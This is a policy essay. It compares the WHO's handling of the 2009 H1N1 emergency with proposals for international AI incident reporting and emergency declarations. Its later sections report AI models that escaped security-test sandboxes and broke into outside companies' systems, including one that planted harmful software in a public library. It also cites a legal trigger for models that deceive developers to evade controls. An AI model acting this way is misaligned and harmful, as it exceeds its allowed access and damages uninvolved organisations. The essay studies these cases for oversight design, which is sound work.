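The WHO also kept the names of the Emergency Committee's members secret, apart from the chair's. It said this protected them from outside pressure, but the secrecy prevented outsiders from checking whether any members had links to companies that stood to gain from a pandemic.

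### The charges of 2010

Cohen and Carter (2010) made the most detailed accusations in *WHO and the pandemic flu “conspiracies”*, a joint investigation by the medical journal BMJ and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism. They found that several experts who helped write the WHO's plans had ties to industry. The WHO prepared its 1999 plan with a scientific group funded entirely by influenza drug manufacturers. Fred Hayden was receiving fees from Roche, the maker of the antiviral Tamiflu, when he wrote the WHO's 2004 guidance on antiviral drugs. The guidance told countries considering such drugs that they would need to stockpile them in advance.

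Hayden said that experts at the meeting behind the guidance had filled out declarations of interest. The journalists asked to see them, and Chan's office refused. The BMJ's editorial, *Conflicts of interest and pandemic flu*, acknowledged that most of the experts had been open about their industry ties elsewhere. The WHO had failed to disclose these ties to the governments and doctors who relied on its advice.

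This evidence is strong on the planning for antiviral drugs but much weaker on the June 2009 decision. Cohen and Carter identified three members of the secret committee. One, Arnold Monto, had received $3,000 in speaker's fees from the vaccine manufacturer GlaxoSmithKline in 2009. The other two reported no personal conflicts of interest. The WHO should have disclosed Monto's fees, but they are hardly enough to explain the committee's unanimous advice.

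The second inquiry came from the Council of Europe, a human rights organization separate from the European Union. Its Parliamentary Assembly, made up of members of national parliaments, has no authority over the WHO. The inquiry's rapporteur, British member of parliament Paul Flynn, criticized the WHO along with European and national health authorities in *The handling of the H1N1 pandemic* (Flynn (2010)). On 24 June 2010 the Assembly endorsed his criticism, claimed "overwhelming evidence that the seriousness of the pandemic was vastly overrated by WHO" (PACE (2010)), and complained of wasted public money and unjustified fear.

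The claim about seriousness leaves out Chan's statement of 11 June 2009, in which she called the pandemic moderate. The complaint about waste is harder to dismiss. Flynn also worried that regulators had approved vaccines too quickly, and this fear proved partly justified. From August 2010, Finland and Sweden reported cases of narcolepsy, a chronic sleep disorder, in young people who had received the vaccine Pandemrix, and later studies confirmed a higher risk.

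Chan rejected the accusation of industry influence in a letter on 8 June, writing, "At no time, not for one second, did commercial interests enter my decision-making" (Mara, 2010, *WHO's Chan Responds To Allegations Of Misconduct On Flu Pandemic*).

### The answer of the Fineberg committee

Chan had proposed the review, which would assess her own conduct. The original reviewers included Mackenzie, whose committee they were examining, though he later resigned. Cohen and Carter also pointed out that 13 of the 29 reviewers came from the roster of experts the WHO uses for its emergency committees. But the reviewers held hearings in public, had full access to the WHO's internal documents, and took evidence from critics, including Flynn and the BMJ's editor.

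The reviewers found no evidence that companies had influenced the WHO's decisions or tried to, but they could not rule it out because they had no power to search the companies' files. The timing supports their finding, since an organization eager to activate vaccine contracts would be unlikely to have waited through May to declare phase 6 while governments pleaded for delay. Eight of the Emergency Committee's 15 members and one adviser answered the reviewers' questions. Some thought the move to phase 6 had come too late and none thought it premature, though they were judging their own advice.

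The influence of governments was easier to see. Governments had made pleas at the Assembly, and Cohen and Carter report that eight badly affected countries also had representatives at the meeting on phase 6, so that the committee would hear their reservations about the economic and social effects.

The reviewers argued that critics who accused the WHO of overreacting should judge it by what it knew at the time. Planners had spent years preparing for H5N1 bird flu, which killed about 60 percent of people with confirmed infections. The first reports from Mexico were also alarming. Of 899 hospital patients there, 58 became critically ill, and 41 percent of those 58 died. In August 2009, advisers to the US president described a possible scenario of 30,000 to 90,000 American deaths. The midpoint of that range was about five times the later estimate of American deaths.

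The principle is right, but the reviewers did not apply it strictly. The American scenario came out two months after the move to phase 6, and the Mexican study only that autumn. Both show that experts were still worried as governments prepared to vaccinate people, but Chan had neither on 11 June. By then the WHO had already published its own assessment that, outside Mexico, the virus tended to cause very mild illness in otherwise healthy people.

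The reviewers' report for the WHO also conceded much of what the critics had said about secrecy and communication:

- The WHO should have named the Emergency Committee's members from the start. Five members and an adviser had declared possible conflicts of interest. The WHO excluded none of them and published the details only when the pandemic was over.
- Chan decided on phase 5 after consulting only the committee's chair, vice-chair and rapporteur.
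- The WHO had no consistent measure of severity. It used words such as "mild" and "moderate" without defining them.
- It stopped holding regular press conferences after declaring the pandemic, and took almost five months to answer the allegation that it had rushed to phase 6 for the industry's benefit.

The reviewers' gravest conclusion was that the world was "ill-prepared to respond to a severe influenza pandemic" and that tens of millions of people could die in one. They asked for a reserve force of health workers and an emergency fund. Three years later, Fineberg knew of no steps toward the fund, according to CIDRAP's *Fineberg*, and governments did not create it until 2015.

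The WHO found it easier to change its own procedures. It has since named the members of its emergency committees while the committees are still working. In 2013 it replaced the six pandemic phases with a simpler scale and told countries to act on their own risk assessments. That weakens the link between the WHO's declarations and national purchases, although a government can still sign a contract that depends on those declarations.

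### The checks on the Director-General

Member states elect the Director-General for five years, with one possible second term. The WHO's Executive Board nominates candidates, and the Assembly votes by secret ballot. In theory, governments can remove a Director-General who has handled an emergency badly, but the Assembly gave Chan a second term in 2012, after H1N1, and Tedros one in 2022, after COVID-19. Each was the only nominee. The prospect of re-election may also make a first-term Director-General cautious about offending governments, including those with an outbreak to hide.

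The Director-General must also report to the Assembly on how the Regulations are working. Governments can question the report, and they control the budget. The Assembly must approve any long extension of temporary recommendations. A government that is still dissatisfied can threaten to leave the WHO, as the United States did, but that weakens the organization it wants to correct.

Review committees can examine events more closely, but the Director-General convenes them, chooses their members and may ignore their advice. Dolea lists reviews in 2011, 2016 and 2021 that identified problems with how emergency committees work. The 2021 review asked for a standard form for public statements, setting out the evidence before the committee and the Director-General's reasons. It also suggested an open call for experts to join the roster. The WHO has adopted the standard form, which is useful, but states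 waited more than ten years after the first emergency for such a basic account of each decision.

Since 2016 a separate Independent Oversight and Advisory Committee has monitored the WHO's Health Emergencies Programme and reported to governments. It reviews money, staff and management as well as particular responses, and it can do so during an emergency. The Director-General appoints its members too, and the committee cannot reverse an emergency declaration.

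No court reviews a declaration either. Only states can be parties to a case at the International Court of Justice, so a government cannot sue the WHO there. The Assembly could ask the court for an advisory opinion, but the opinion would not be binding. The WHO is also generally immune from suit in national courts. An exporter who loses a season's sales after a mistaken declaration has nowhere to claim compensation.

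People whom governments detain or quarantine in an emergency have little international protection. The Regulations require states to respect human rights, but in 2011 Fineberg's committee found that the WHO did not monitor whether they complied and had no mandate to investigate. The committee called the lack of monitoring a weakness and suggested that the WHO at least consult governments when the press reported abuses.

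Almost all of these checks happen after the event. They also work better against a declaration than against a failure to declare, because a declaration comes with a published statement. If a Director-General never convenes a committee, there may be no recorded decision to review.

### Too much power or too little

In 2014, Tine Hanrieder and Christian Kreuder-Sonnen argued that these checks on the WHO are too weak for the power they are supposed to control. In their account, governments made the WHO's crisis powers permanent when they wrote its improvised SARS measures into the Regulations. In 2009, the WHO could use those powers on its own judgment that a crisis existed.

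In many national constitutions, a parliament must approve or extend a state of emergency, and courts can often review it. The WHO's Director-General needs no such approval to declare an emergency, and the definition of an emergency leaves the Director-General wide discretion. The WHO may also gain attention and money from an emergency, so it has some incentive to find one. Even a health official who sincerely wants to prevent deaths will tend to see the case for acting more clearly than the costs to trade or liberty.

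The opposing view is that the WHO is too weak to abuse its powers, and that further limits would restrain the least powerful actor in the system. Unlike a government that declares a state of emergency, the Director-General cannot detain people and can only give advice. Fineberg's committee considered the lack of enforceable sanctions the most important structural shortcoming of the Regulations. It found that, in 2009, apparently none of the countries that went beyond the WHO's advice on travel and trade had volunteered their reasons, though the rules required them to.

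This is a good answer to the fear that the WHO might impose lockdowns, but it doesn't address what happened in 2009. The move to phase 6 was not binding, yet it activated contracts that cost governments a great deal of money. The WHO's travel advice during SARS was also non-binding, and it did economic damage. The case for accountability depends on the effects that follow when governments, companies and travelers act on what the WHO says.

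The kind of limit placed on the WHO matters more than the number of limits. If a court or a vote of governments had to approve each declaration, an affected state would have time to obstruct it, and a fast-moving virus would spread in the meantime. Publishing the members' names, their interests and the reasons for a decision takes little time, and would have answered much of the suspicion of 2010.

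### Blame for alarm and blame for delay

Critics blamed Chan in 2010 for overreacting to H1N1. When she took more than four months to declare an emergency over Ebola in 2014, an outside panel said she had done too little. The earlier criticism gave her a reason to hesitate, but nobody can be sure that it contributed to the delay.

A simple calculation shows how blame can distort the decision. Let *p* be the probability that an outbreak will become severe. Let *F* be the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of failing to warn the world about a severe outbreak. Assume for simplicity that a timely warning avoids all of *M*. Declaring an emergency is then worthwhile when *pM > (1 − p)F*, which means when:

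*p > F / (F + M)*

Suppose a missed pandemic would do 99 times as much harm as a false alarm. The Director-General should then declare an emergency whenever the chance of a severe outbreak is above 1 percent. But if critics would blame the Director-General equally for either mistake, declaring an emergency minimizes the expected blame only when that chance is above 50 percent. A scandal over a false alarm raises this second threshold and a scandal over a delay lowers it, though neither changes how much harm a virus can do.

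Suppose a 10 percent risk is enough to justify declaring an emergency. A Director-General who declared one at every such risk would be acting correctly, yet nine out of ten declarations would look like overreactions in hindsight. Reviewers can judge these decisions fairly only if they know what odds the Director-General saw at the time. Fineberg's committee recommended that the WHO publish an estimate of severity early in each influenza pandemic, state how uncertain it was, and revise it as evidence came in.

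## Proposals that borrow from the health rules for AI

No organization has the WHO's emergency role for AI. No treaty requires governments to tell one another about a dangerous AI incident, and no official can declare an international AI emergency. Several proposals would fill part of this gap by borrowing different parts of the Regulations, but most do not say exactly who would own the risk.

### What each proposal borrows

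The companies that build the most advanced AI models publish safety policies, which describe the dangerous abilities they test for and the precautions they will take. Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that these policies concentrate on prevention and neglect how different organizations would work together if prevention failed. Among other precedents, Mengesha cites the duty to notify the WHO within a fixed time. The duty is useful because everyone gets the same warning, and knows that the others have it, while the facts are still uncertain.

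Mengesha's own proposal, which includes no such duty, is a registry kept by a public authority. AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans in it before any crisis. Each plan would state what would trigger action, what the organization would then do, and what resources it would commit. Mengesha thinks current policies do not cover the ambiguous case of a model that copies itself out of its developer's systems but cannot improve itself any further. With the registry, the developer would already know which cloud providers intended to shut down suspicious accounts, and at what point. An organization with good plans could gain access to public contracts or computing power, and one that ignored its own triggers could forfeit a bond.

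The registry would make a response easier to coordinate, but somebody would still have to discover the incident and tell the others. Mengesha also does not say whether the authority would be national or international, so the new task has no designated international owner.

*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), from the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, deals more with what happens once an emergency has begun. It recommends that countries be able to act together against an extreme AI risk, for example by suspending dangerous experiments, halting the deployment of a model or freezing flows of money. It cites the Emergency Committee as the precedent.

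The IHR Emergency Committee is a poor model for a body that could halt an AI deployment, because it only advises the WHO Director-General, whose own recommendations are not binding. Such a body would need far more authority than states have ever given the WHO.

The World Internet Conference also treats epidemic reporting as a model for sharing information about AI risks. It proposes a new platform with a mandate from the UN General Assembly, built on the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. The platform would set standards and have some power to oversee states, and international conventions could gradually make states' duties binding. This is close to creating a new international owner, though it would be part of the UN.

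*The World Is Not Prepared for an AI Emergency*, by Truby, a legal scholar at the NUS Centre for International Law, borrows the idea of a declared emergency. The article probably first appeared in TIME, since the center's *We Need a Plan for When Superintelligent AI Breaks Loose* describes a later article as Truby's second opinion piece for that magazine. Truby defines an AI emergency as an extraordinary event that risks severe harm across borders and that no single country can cope with. The first two conditions resemble those for a public health emergency of international concern. The third is stricter, because the Regulations require only that an event may need a coordinated response.

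Truby's definition is broader in another respect, because it covers events in which officials only suspect that AI played a part. An AI emergency may at first look like an ordinary power cut or software failure. Governments would agree in advance on triggers, a scale of severity, a global coordinator and a way to exchange reports within minutes. They would also list containment measures, such as slowing risky AI services or switching critical infrastructure to manual control. Each country would have an AI contact point that others could reach at any hour, much like a National Focal Point.

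Truby wants the UN to oversee all this without a new agency. But Truby does not say which UN official would declare the emergency, and under the Regulations the decision to declare one was the hardest to get right.

In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the London policy institute Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) treat COVID-19 mainly as an example of what to avoid. They argue that the WHO had no means of enforcement and was too weak before the crisis to become an effective coordinator during it. They contrast this with the financial crisis of 2008, when central banks and finance ministries already had the staff and legal powers to act. They conclude that governments should strengthen institutions before an AI crisis.

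They do borrow the WHO's practice of bringing experts from several countries together during an outbreak. They propose similar rapid-response teams to diagnose AI threats and help contain them. The teams would belong to the international network of AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced models. They would start among allied countries that already share intelligence. Governments would give the institutes formal roles in a crisis and draft treaties in advance for quick adoption afterward. The UN's technology office could write procedures for incidents that cross borders. Responsibility would therefore stay divided among existing bodies.

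A crisis role would be a large change for the safety institutes. Their network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, according to an article that Singapore Law Watch republished. Measuring what a model can do in a laboratory is useful preparation for an emergency, but containing an emergency is different work.

*We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action* (Chesterman and Hall, 2026) calls for a new international agency that would maintain evidence on AI, help governments build their capacity to regulate, and support common standards for testing and for reporting incidents. The tasks it lists do not include declaring emergencies, so even this agency would do only part of the WHO's job.

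A national scheme could work without any of these bodies. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that AI companies quickly notify a government agency, if necessary through a 24-hour phone line, and that the agency coordinate containment. Its models are nuclear power, aviation and research on dangerous pathogens. Such an agency could give orders to companies in its own country, whereas the WHO cannot give orders to governments. However, other countries would depend on the agency to warn them.

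### A test on ten incidents

An international body would also need a rule for deciding which AI incidents concern other countries. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, wrote such a rule and tried it on ten recorded incidents. They drew on AI law and on reporting rules in health, finance, nuclear safety and cybersecurity. An official would work through eight criteria in order:

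1. Was AI a cause of the event, and how certain is this?
2. Does existing law exclude the event, for example because it is military?
3. Did a model help someone with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, did its weights leak or get stolen, or did its developer lose control of it?
4. Does the event share a root cause with earlier ones? If so, the official assesses them together.
5. Has a recognized kind of harm occurred, and does it reach one of the top two of five levels of severity?
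6. Does containing the event require international coordination?
7. Would permanent damage in one country have effects in others?
8. Did a narrowly avoided incident reveal a weakness that other systems or countries share?

In the proposal by Gomez and colleagues, an official discards an incident, issues an alert about it so that countries can share information or offer help, or escalates it for international coordination. They do not name a body to receive escalated incidents.

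The third criterion comes from the decision instrument in the Regulations, which requires countries to report even a single case of smallpox. Similarly, an official would escalate the theft of a model's weights before anyone had used them to do harm. Under the proposal, such early escalation is justified when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is otherwise likely, and no single party can see both the danger and its results. For example, a developer may notice that a user got help with a weapon, but not what the user did next.

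The team escalated five of the ten incidents, issued alerts for two and discarded three.

| Incident | Result |
|---|---|
| State-backed hackers used Anthropic's coding tool to speed up espionage in several countries | Escalate |
| Users of the chatbot Grok made sexualized images of people without their consent | Escalate |
| Users of several chatbots showed signs of psychological harm | Escalate |
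| Russian military intelligence funded influence campaigns that used AI-generated news | Escalate |
| More than 280 websites planted Russian disinformation for AI models to learn from | Escalate |
| Researchers found an open database with 1.5 million access tokens for AI agents | Alert |
| A coding agent publicly attacked a programmer who had rejected its work | Alert |
| Indian police stopped an alleged plot to use the poison ricin; AI's role was unconfirmed | Discard |
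| The Israeli military reportedly used AI to identify targets | Discard |
| OpenAI allegedly did not warn the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard |

The criteria worked best for sudden, severe events in which AI clearly played a part. The espionage campaign immediately met the third criterion, although the paper's summary of that criterion does not mention cyberattacks. The full definition is in a companion paper.

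The results for Grok and for psychological harm are harder to follow. Each image or conversation alone was below the threshold, so the team grouped them under the fourth criterion and judged the combined harm severe. But when the team applied the numerical descriptions on its severity scale, neither case reached the required level in any one category of harm. Both scored one level lower in several categories, and the scale has no way to combine scores across categories. The decision to escalate them therefore seems to have depended more on the team's judgment than on the written rule.

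The ricin case shows a weakness in the first criterion. The team discarded it because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved, and the accused already knew some toxicology. That may have been right, but Truby would want governments to treat a credible suspicion as enough. The health rules are similar in that an unknown cause makes an outbreak unusual, which counts toward notification. Since the first criterion depends on how sure officials are that AI played a role, an AI body could include suspected cases by requiring less certainty for the most dangerous kinds of event.

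Gomez and colleagues wrote the criteria, chose the incidents and judged the results, with no independent list of right answers to check against. Ten cases are also too few to estimate how often the criteria would fail. The exercise is better evidence of where such rules fail than of how accurate they are.

### Four causes of missed incidents

The authors traced missed incidents to four features of current rules.

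The most serious problem for catastrophic risk is that the rules usually require a report only after harm has occurred. Under California's law, for instance, the theft of a model's weights becomes reportable only once it has led to harm such as death or injury. By then, the time when a warning would have been most useful has passed.

Current rules also assess incidents one at a time. At its peak, Grok was producing about 6,700 sexualized images an hour, but no single image would have counted as a severe incident. European law on the digital security of financial firms addresses this by requiring firms to assess incidents with the same root cause together.

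Some legal thresholds are hard for a company to apply. The EU AI Act counts a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights as a serious incident, so a developer would have to work out which laws are relevant and what a breach of each would look like in its own data. California law defines a catastrophic risk more precisely, as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Gomez and colleagues object that a breach affecting 10,000 people could fall below both figures. This gap is narrower than they suggest, because California's other types of incident do not depend on those figures.

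The remaining problem is that the rules are designed for events with a beginning and an end. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07 percent of its weekly users, some 500,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. This did not become an incident on any particular day, and if officials escalated it whenever harm was present, the alert would be permanent. The paper suggests watching for abnormal changes in the rate or severity of harm, as banks do with losses from fraud. Companies would first have to agree on what to count and then measure it continuously. At present they publish only occasional studies, and the paper's own criteria do not yet include such monitoring.

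Better data from AI companies would not be enough. Intelligence analysts, journalists and media auditors uncovered the Russian influence campaigns, and the companies' own records would not have revealed the pattern. The WHO also relies on outside sources.

### Duties to report now in force

A few governments already require AI companies to report incidents. The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which are the most capable ones, to report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. A voluntary Code of Practice adds time limits for these reports. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025) compares these limits with the rules elsewhere. A company that does not sign the Code must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. Under the Code, reporting an incident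 is not an admission of wrongdoing. This makes reporting less damaging for a company, as milder travel bans would for a government with an outbreak.

The Act also covers high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or education, but the EU has postponed the duties that apply to them, which the law firm Pinsent Masons says include incident reporting. These duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and on 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The news site Forkast reports that the change took effect on 27 July 2026, and that in June only nine of the 27 member states had fully appointed the authorities that were to oversee the Act.

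The same law strengthened the AI Office. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the office is now the sole supervisor of AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and it will receive reports of serious incidents. For these systems, a company deals with one supervisor instead of a different one in each country.

California's Senate Bill 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Developers must report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*. Developers have only 24 hours if people are in imminent danger, and the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill says this faster report goes to law enforcement. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) says the duty covers only large developers, but the Assembly's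 analysis says it covers any developer of a frontier model (one of the most advanced models).

| | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Developers of frontier models |
| To whom | The AI Office | The state Office of Emergency Services; law enforcement if danger is imminent |
| How fast | 2 days for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 days for serious cybersecurity breaches; other limits for other harms | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if danger is imminent |
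| Must harm have occurred? | Under the Act, almost always; the Code's limit for cybersecurity breaches may apply earlier | Usually, but not when a model deceives its developer to get around controls |

Gomez and colleagues found that the exception for deception is the only trigger in the two laws that applies without confirmed harm. It matters because a model deceiving its developer may be an early sign of loss of control.

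An incident report in California can be short. According to the legal text on Counsel Stack, it covers the date, a plain description of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. Internal use matters because a company may run its most capable model for months before the public has access to it. Large developers must also send the state confidential summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

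California's *SB 53* also lets members of the public report incidents. This gives the state a second source of information, as news reports do for the WHO, though outsiders are unlikely to see what happens inside a developer's systems.

Other governments are taking similar steps. New York's governor signed a law in December 2025 that would require large developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Zhang and colleagues report that Chinese rules already require companies to report incidents. Guidelines issued in September 2025 sort security incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and recommend that companies monitor their models' inputs and outputs. Zhang and colleagues note that China's existing measures deal mainly with harmful content and security,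 and less with preventing catastrophes.

### Where the reports stop

None of these laws requires reports to be sent to a global body. Reports under the EU's rules go to the AI Office, which acts for 27 countries but has no duty to inform the rest of the world. Reports in California go to a state emergency office. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the state may, but need not, pass them to the legislature, the governor or the federal government.

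The public learns little from the Californian reports because the state legislature exempted them from California's public records law. The emergency office will publish anonymized summaries each year from 2027, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. Confidentiality may make companies more willing to report. But the WHO can share a government's report with all other states in a declared emergency, and neither California nor the EU has a comparable duty toward foreign governments.

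Suppose a Californian company discovers that intruders have copied the weights of its most capable model, but nobody has yet been harmed. SB 53 probably does not require the company to report the theft. If it sells the model in Europe and has signed the Code, the theft would probably count as a serious cybersecurity breach, which the company should report to the AI Office within five days. The governments of India, Japan and Brazil might learn of the theft only from the news, even though the thieves could run the model from any of those countries.

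If the intruders had instead stolen nothing, but the company had found that the model was deceiving its staff to avoid their controls, California would be entitled to a report within 15 days. The EU's definition of a serious incident would probably not apply until the deception caused harm.

The closest thing to an international record of AI incidents is the AI Incidents Monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. The monitor collects incidents from news reports. According to the World Internet Conference, its yearly total rose from about 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024, though some of that rise must reflect greater press interest in AI. The monitor resembles the WHO's scanning of the news, but the OECD has no right to demand that a government or company confirm what it finds.

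## How far the health model fits an AI emergency

In the summer of 2026, several AI companies disclosed that their models had broken into outside organizations' systems during security tests. The known damage was small, but the incidents surprised the developers, came to light late and harmed organizations that had no part in the tests. These features make them a useful case for trying out rules modeled on those for disease outbreaks.

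### The security tests of 2026

Before releasing a model, developers test how well it can attack computer systems. They switch off its usual safeguards and give it a practice target, normally in an environment with no internet connection. In July 2026 OpenAI's models got out of such an environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. Hugging Face detected the attack and announced it on 16 July, according to Arnold and Llerena's *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026). OpenAI identified its own models as the cause five days later. It had missed several warning signs in the weeks before the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

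The news led Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, to search its own records. According to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began the search on 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day. By the next day it had found three incidents among 141,006 test runs, the earliest from April. It had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. On 27 July it notified the affected organizations and the outside company that had built the tests. The two affected organizations it reached had not noticed anything. Anthropic published its findings on 30 July.

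In one of the three incidents, a model placed harmful software in a public library. Fifteen outside systems ran it within about an hour, before the library's security systems removed it.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that on 4 August the UK government's AI Security Institute reported unauthorized actions by a Claude model in the institute's own tests. Gold, in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, reports that a Meta model broke into another company's systems. According to Willison (2026), Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems in May, and Google confirmed this only months later. The same testing company, Irregular, was involved at Anthropic, Meta and Google.

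### Trying out the flowchart

Suppose states had adopted an AI version of Annex 2, with the same time limits and an international director who could declare an emergency. The table applies this version to Anthropic's three incidents as they stood on Friday, 24 July. The answers are hypothetical, and no official body has made such an assessment.

| Question | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Is the harm serious? | Doubtful | The worst known loss was credentials and several hundred rows of one company's data |
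| Is the event unusual or unexpected? | Yes | The developer had not foreseen it, and OpenAI had disclosed the first comparable case only three days earlier |
| Is there a significant risk of international spread? | Yes | Anyone in the world could download software from the library, and other developers used the same testing company |
| Is there a significant risk that other governments restrict the model? | Possible | Regulators might limit a model that had attacked real companies |

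Two clear answers of yes would be enough to require notification, even though the harm was limited.

It is less obvious which state would have to notify. An outbreak occurs where the patients are, but an intrusion takes place in the developer's country, the victim's country and wherever the machines are. The United States would be the practical choice, because Anthropic is American and only Anthropic knew about the intrusion. The victims had not noticed it, so their governments could not have reported it. An AI rule would therefore have to put the main duty on the developer's home state and let other states report what they find, as they do with imported cases of disease. Britain would have reported its institute's discovery under the second provision.

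If Anthropic had told the US government on 24 July, the 48 hours allowed for assessment would have ended on Sunday and the 24 hours allowed for notification on Monday, 27 July. Anthropic contacted the victims that day and told the public three days later, so under these time limits other governments would have found out at most three days earlier. The European Commission would have gained less time. Its officials told Foo that both OpenAI and Anthropic had informed it before going public (*EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*).

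The longer delay was the three months between April and the search in July. A notification deadline doesn't help with an incident that nobody has found, as the Bundibugyo outbreak in the Congo also showed. Requiring developers to search the records of dangerous tests would have helped more.

The international director would then have had to decide whether to declare an emergency. A definition copied from the Regulations would have allowed a declaration, since the Regulations' definition doesn't mention severity. Declaring one on 24 July would still have been hard to justify, because the attacks were over and the models had kept to the tasks they were given. By early August, with cases at three developers and a government institute, it made sense to warn every developer. That calls for an alert below the level of an emergency, and the health rules don't have one.

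Most of the useful advice would have been for companies to stop such tests until someone had checked that the environment was sealed, search old records, and watch the tests as they ran. Governments would mainly have passed this on to the developers and testing companies in their territory. Irregular's part resembles that of a supplier whose contaminated ingredient reaches several food manufacturers. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January. If it had found that one at the time and shared the news, Google might have checked its own tests before May.

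### Who holds the evidence

Doctors, relatives, journalists and neighboring countries can all notice unusual deaths, but the best evidence of an AI incident is usually in a company's private records. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 14 specialists about how outsiders might detect an AI system operating beyond human control. It concludes that public information can reveal anomalies but cannot confirm a loss of control in real time, because companies hold much of the most useful evidence, such as internal logs.

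A company's silence is therefore hard to interpret. After Anthropic's disclosure, the Californian broadcaster KQED pointed out that other developers' failure to publish similar reports did not mean they had nothing to report. Meta's confirmation came within days, and Google's within months.

Victims sometimes detect AI incidents themselves, as Hugging Face did. A government that runs its own tests of AI models, as Britain does, need not rely entirely on developers, but most governments have no institute to run them. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed the published arrangements of 24 countries and found that fewer than 30 percent had reasonably stable systems for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses. The assessment would have missed confidential arrangements, which may be important where national security is involved.

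Developers are also concentrated in very few countries. Wilkinson and colleagues describe the United States and China as far ahead, together outspending the rest of the world. This concentration weakens the bargain behind the health rules. Any state could be the source or the victim of the next outbreak, so each has some interest in a duty that binds everyone. In AI, two states would send most of the reports and the others would mostly receive them. Those two would need another reason to take part, and the best one is probably fear of an accident in the other's laboratories.

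Even a willing government can report only what its companies tell it. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, observes that a few private companies decide what to build, how quickly, with what safeguards and when to release it, but that states still have formidable powers over these companies. An agreement between governments would therefore depend on each government using those powers over its own companies.

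### Findings that governments keep secret

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. They saw no immediate threat to the public, and said the newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers were not affected.

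*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the private talks had been going on since the summer. The companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The US administration asked them to pause the work, partly because intelligence officials feared China might steal it.

Early publication of a virus's genome mostly helps defenders, because laboratories everywhere can use it to develop tests, but a published method of breaking encryption helps attackers until everyone has replaced the weak systems. Anthropic and OpenAI themselves expect to finish replacing theirs only in the first half of 2027. A duty to send full technical details abroad within 24 hours would therefore be dangerous, and no government would comply.

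A warning does not have to contain the method. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, publicly advised an immediate move to the newer standards. An international body could pass on such advice, but other governments would have to take it on trust from an agency that might benefit if they were slow to change their codes. A health ministry has no comparable interest in keeping a virus circulating.

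VandeHei also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally slows them down, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. The United States thus has something close to a national risk owner, with technical staff and real authority. But an owner must also answer for its decisions, which it can't do if outsiders don't know about them.

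### An hour and several months

The harmful software in the Anthropic case ran on 15 systems in about an hour. At its fastest, the WHO's Emergency Committee has taken about two days to meet. Only an automatic defense could have acted in time, and the library happened to have one. For harm this fast, software libraries, cloud companies and developers need defenses running beforehand.

Other parts of the same events unfolded more slowly. Anthropic reported in September that each test run lasted about 10 to 34 hours, and that the January incident went unnoticed until August. OpenAI had weeks of warning signs. An international body that acts within days would have been far too slow to stop the software from spreading, but quick enough to stop other developers from repeating the mistake.

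Governments would often be slow too. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) asked which capabilities a government would need in a range of severe AI scenarios. They judged that most of the capabilities they rated could not be used in time without specific preparation, especially in loss-of-control scenarios. The evidence is thin, because the pilot covered only 13 of 65 capabilities, with no more than two ratings for each. The finding is still believable, given how long treatment centers and tests took in the Ebola epidemics.

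### No agreed test

Laboratories can usually confirm which virus a patient has, although using the wrong test produced false negatives in the Congo in 2026. There is no agreed way to tell whether an AI model misbehaved or was misled by a badly built test. In July Anthropic considered its incidents closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, meaning that the models themselves were not the main problem. In September it decided that the models had been misaligned, because they had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on and had been reckless about possible harm.

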